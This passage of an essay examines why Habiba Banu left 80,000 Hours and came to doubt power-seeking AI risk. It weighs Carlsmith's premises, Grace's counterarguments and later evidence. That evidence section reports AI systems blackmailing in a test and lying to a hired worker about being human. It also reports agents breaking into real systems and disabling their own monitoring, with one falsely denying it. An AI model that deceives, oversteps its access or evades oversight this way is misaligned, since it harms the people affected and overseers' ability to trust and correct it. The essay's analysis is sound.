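The usual argument for working on AI risk is that far more people could live in the future than are alive now, so even a small cut in the risk of extinction does a huge amount of good in expectation. Banu accepted a version of this, and told Hear This Idea that most of whatever people value, including knowledge and beauty, probably lies in the future. But they also cared about justice and being a good person. They had come to effective altruism feeling that a middle-class British upbringing had given them far more than they needed.

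Banu therefore offered reasons that might appeal to people with similar instincts. One was that the people who suffer from a catastrophe may have done nothing to cause it. Many people see climate change this way, since it will do the most harm in poor countries that produced little of the pollution. Banu told 80,000 Hours that the same applied to other catastrophes. A textile worker in Bangladesh has no part in creating misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers didn't intend, but could suffer because of it. A subsistence farmer in Kenya could die from a virus that a distant laboratory had made more dangerous. This also bears on governance, though Banu didn't say so, because neither the worker nor the farmer can vote for the officials who regulate the AI companies and laboratories.

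People who haven't been born can't vote, and Banu thought politics, business and even charities barely considered them. Banu compared this neglect with the injustices that the civil rights and women's rights movements had fought. Fin asked whether people who never come to exist have lost anything. Banu thought the argument for protecting future people worked best for those who will exist but could have terrible lives, for example under a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

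Banu found extinction harder to fit into their ethical views. They thought a long future full of happy people would be better than a short one, but they felt obligations mainly to particular individuals. They preferred two arguments from *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, that treat humanity as if it were one person. One is that humanity would lose its potential by dying out early, as a child does by dying young. The other is that humanity can't make amends for past injustices unless it survives.

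Banu didn't consider these arguments decisive, but found it reassuring that several moral views supported the same work. Their instinct to help the worst-off weighed against this work, because if life keeps improving, the worst-off people anyone can help may be those alive today. Banu's partial answer was that someone unsure which moral view is right should be slow to dismiss the interests of future people, because so much could be at stake. This answer isn't entirely satisfying, since it lets the size of the future outweigh the claims of poor people today, and many people who share Banu's instinct find that reasoning unconvincing.

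Some callers accepted the case in theory but doubted that it would motivate them day to day. Banu thought most of them were worrying too much. Few people outside teaching and healthcare meet the people they help, and most jobs have deadlines and projects that give a sense of progress. Banu had worked hard as a consultant even though the work had nothing to do with their deepest values. Banu added that if a problem is hard to care about, other people probably avoid it too, so one more person may make a bigger difference.

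### The 2023 note

These moral arguments explain why a catastrophe would matter, but not how likely one is. The textile worker has a complaint against AI developers only if their systems put her at risk. Several moral views can therefore support a career working on AI risk, but if the risk is not real, they are all wrong for the same reason. By 2023, Banu had begun to doubt the factual claims about risk that these arguments depend on.

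Banu (2023) explained their departure from 80,000 Hours in a forum note, written days before a London conference in May 2023 (*EA organization updates May 2023*, 2023). The first reason they gave was that they wanted a new challenge and thought they might make a good founder.

The second was the state of effective altruism. After the crises of the previous months, Banu was less sure how much good building the movement did, and wanted work that helped people more directly. Earlier that year they had joined an argument about the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI and other large-scale risks, which had considered and then rejected a grant connected with a far-right Swedish newspaper. Banu argued that if a community discourages anger, the people most hurt will stay silent and the discussion will be skewed towards those who care less. Banu didn't break with the movement,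 though. They wrote that they wanted to step away "at least for a bit". Heston and Banu also said in *Spiro new TB charity raising seed funds* that they were approaching people in the effective altruism network for money.

AI came third. Banu wrote that over the past year they had become "relatively less convinced" of existential risk from AI. They particularly doubted that "agentic deceptive strategically-aware power-seeking AI is likely". They found some counterarguments fairly convincing and worried about the quality of reasoning and debate on the subject. But they were still worried about "a whole host of non-x-risk dangers from advanced AI", meaning dangers short of an existential catastrophe.

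Banu gave no probabilities, so it is unclear how much their view had changed. Their doubts about AI made them keener to work on either biological risks or global health, so they were still interested in large-scale risks in general. The training programme they were joining covered both fields.

### The argument Banu came to doubt

Banu's description of the AI they thought unlikely closely resembles the terms of a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* divides Carlsmith's six premises into two groups. The first two say that people will be able to build AI systems that make plans and understand their own situation, and will have strong reasons to do so. The other four describe how this could end in catastrophe:

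- Safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use.
- Some systems will seek power in ways nobody intended, causing perhaps more than $1 trillion of damage.
- This will grow until humanity has permanently lost control.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of the catastrophe. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the catastrophe would have a 26% chance. Lowering just one premise's probability to 40% would halve the result to 13%. Banu could therefore have become much less worried without rejecting most of the argument.

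Banu linked to two counterarguments but didn't describe them. Grace covered much the same ground in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (August 2022), looking for gaps in three claims. Grace's objections may not be the ones that persuaded Banu.

The first is that superhuman AI will be goal-directed, because such systems would be useful to businesses and training might produce them by accident. Grace replied that people use "goal-directed" to mean several things. The argument depends on AI that comes close to pursuing one aim at any cost, and a system can carry out a plan for a customer without doing that.

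The next claim is that the AI's goals will be bad. Grace answered that goals slightly different from ours need not lead to disaster, and that machine learning can pick up subtle things. For example, image models learned to draw convincing human faces even though nobody could write down exactly what makes a face look right. This reply is weaker than it seems, because a system could understand human values perfectly and still act on something else.

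The last claim is that superhuman AI could overpower humanity. Grace pointed out that humans owe their success largely to cooperation and shared knowledge, rather than to individual intelligence. People might also have other powerful machines to help them against a hostile AI, though that would be less reassuring if the machines cooperated with each other.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argued that earlier work had answered some of these objections and that a slightly different version of the argument avoids the rest. They thought current AI safety methods were probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's counterarguments* also judged all three claims likely, but its author said that changing their mind about any one of them would change their overall view of the risk.

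### The evidence since

Banu had little direct evidence to go on in 2023. *Early warning signs that AI systems might seek power*, from 80,000 Hours, describes the danger as purely theoretical when 80,000 Hours began to worry about it in 2016. The organisation now cites an Anthropic study in which models could fail at a task or succeed by doing something harmful, such as blackmail, and consistently chose harm. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes an AI that hired an online worker in early 2023 to solve a puzzle designed to block bots. When he asked if it was a robot, it said it was a person with poor eyesight. Both examples count against the idea that AI is unlikely to deceive or harm people to finish a task. Neither shows an AI seeking lasting power, and in the blackmail study the researchers set up the choice.

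In 2026, AI companies reported incidents outside such artificial settings. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that they weren't. Anthropic judged this reckless and misaligned, but found no attempt to hide it. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

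There is also evidence that the immediate danger is low. In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessment. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards worked well. It also said the assessment was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

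Banu's doubt is harder to defend now than in May 2023, because AI agents are widely used and some deceive people. It is still unclear whether they will seek power for its own sake or as a step towards other goals, since the agents in these incidents seem to have been trying to finish their tasks. METR's finding is reassuring only for now, because AI companies are working hard to remove the limits it relies on.

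Banu may have changed their mind again, but they have made no known public statement on AI risk since the 2023 note. Their later comments in *All of Habiba Banu's Comments + Replies* are mostly about malaria and tuberculosis, and they didn't discuss AI in *Spiro* (2026).

### The opposite decision at 80,000 Hours

While Banu was building a tuberculosis charity, their former employer moved further towards AI. Its focus on artificial general intelligence makes sense if the technology could arrive within a few years and too few people are preparing for it. Specialised advisers also know more of the relevant employers and experts, so they can make better introductions.

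But there are good objections to this change. Banu said in 2022 that the team tried not to change its advice too radically or too quickly, because people commit to careers for decades. Someone halfway through a doctorate can't easily follow an organisation that changes its focus in a year. The change leaves less help for people who would do more good in another field, such as animal welfare. It also makes a shared mistake more likely to go unnoticed, since an adviser whose employer has already chosen AI has less reason to question that choice. The decision may still be right for 80,000 Hours, but a reader who hasn't yet chosen a problem should also get advice from people who disagree with it.

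### Governance careers without the existential-risk premise

Banu didn't say what their doubts meant for the people they had encouraged to work on AI. How much the doubts matter depends on the job. If power-seeking AI is very unlikely, an engineer who studies how to stop models from deceiving their developers, or an official who writes rules for shutting down a system that escapes control, has much less reason to continue.

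Other governance work would still be useful. Governments need to decide who pays when an AI system causes harm, and how far the police may use AI to watch people. They also need to stop criminals from using it for fraud or to make biological weapons. Such weapons could threaten humanity's survival, so someone can doubt that AI will seek power and still take existential risk from AI seriously. Banu didn't say which of the other dangers worried them. Banu's doubt weakens the case for technical safety work more than the case for governance, which deals with a wider range of harms.

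The two views are compatible. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he no longer found the central argument of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* very compelling, but he still considered AI safety and AI governance high priorities for research.

But a problem can be worth working on and still not be the best choice. Without the existential risk, AI governance has to compete with problems like tuberculosis, which kills about 1.3 million people a year. Many lawyers and regulators already work on fraud and surveillance, so one more person may add less.

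A person's values affect how much doubt it takes to change the ranking. Someone who gives future lives the same weight as present ones might keep AI at the top even if their estimate of the risk fell from 10% to 1%, as long as their work could still reduce it. Banu felt less obligation to people who might never exist and more to the worst-off people alive today, so a smaller drop could change their ranking. Their move to global health therefore fits the values they had described in 2022.

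Nora, the politics graduate in the earlier example, ranked AI only slightly above pandemics, so becoming modestly less confident about AI risk would reverse the order. She could use her experience of drafting policy at a health ministry. Before specialising further, she should ask whether her next job would still seem worthwhile if she thought the existential risk was a tenth as high.
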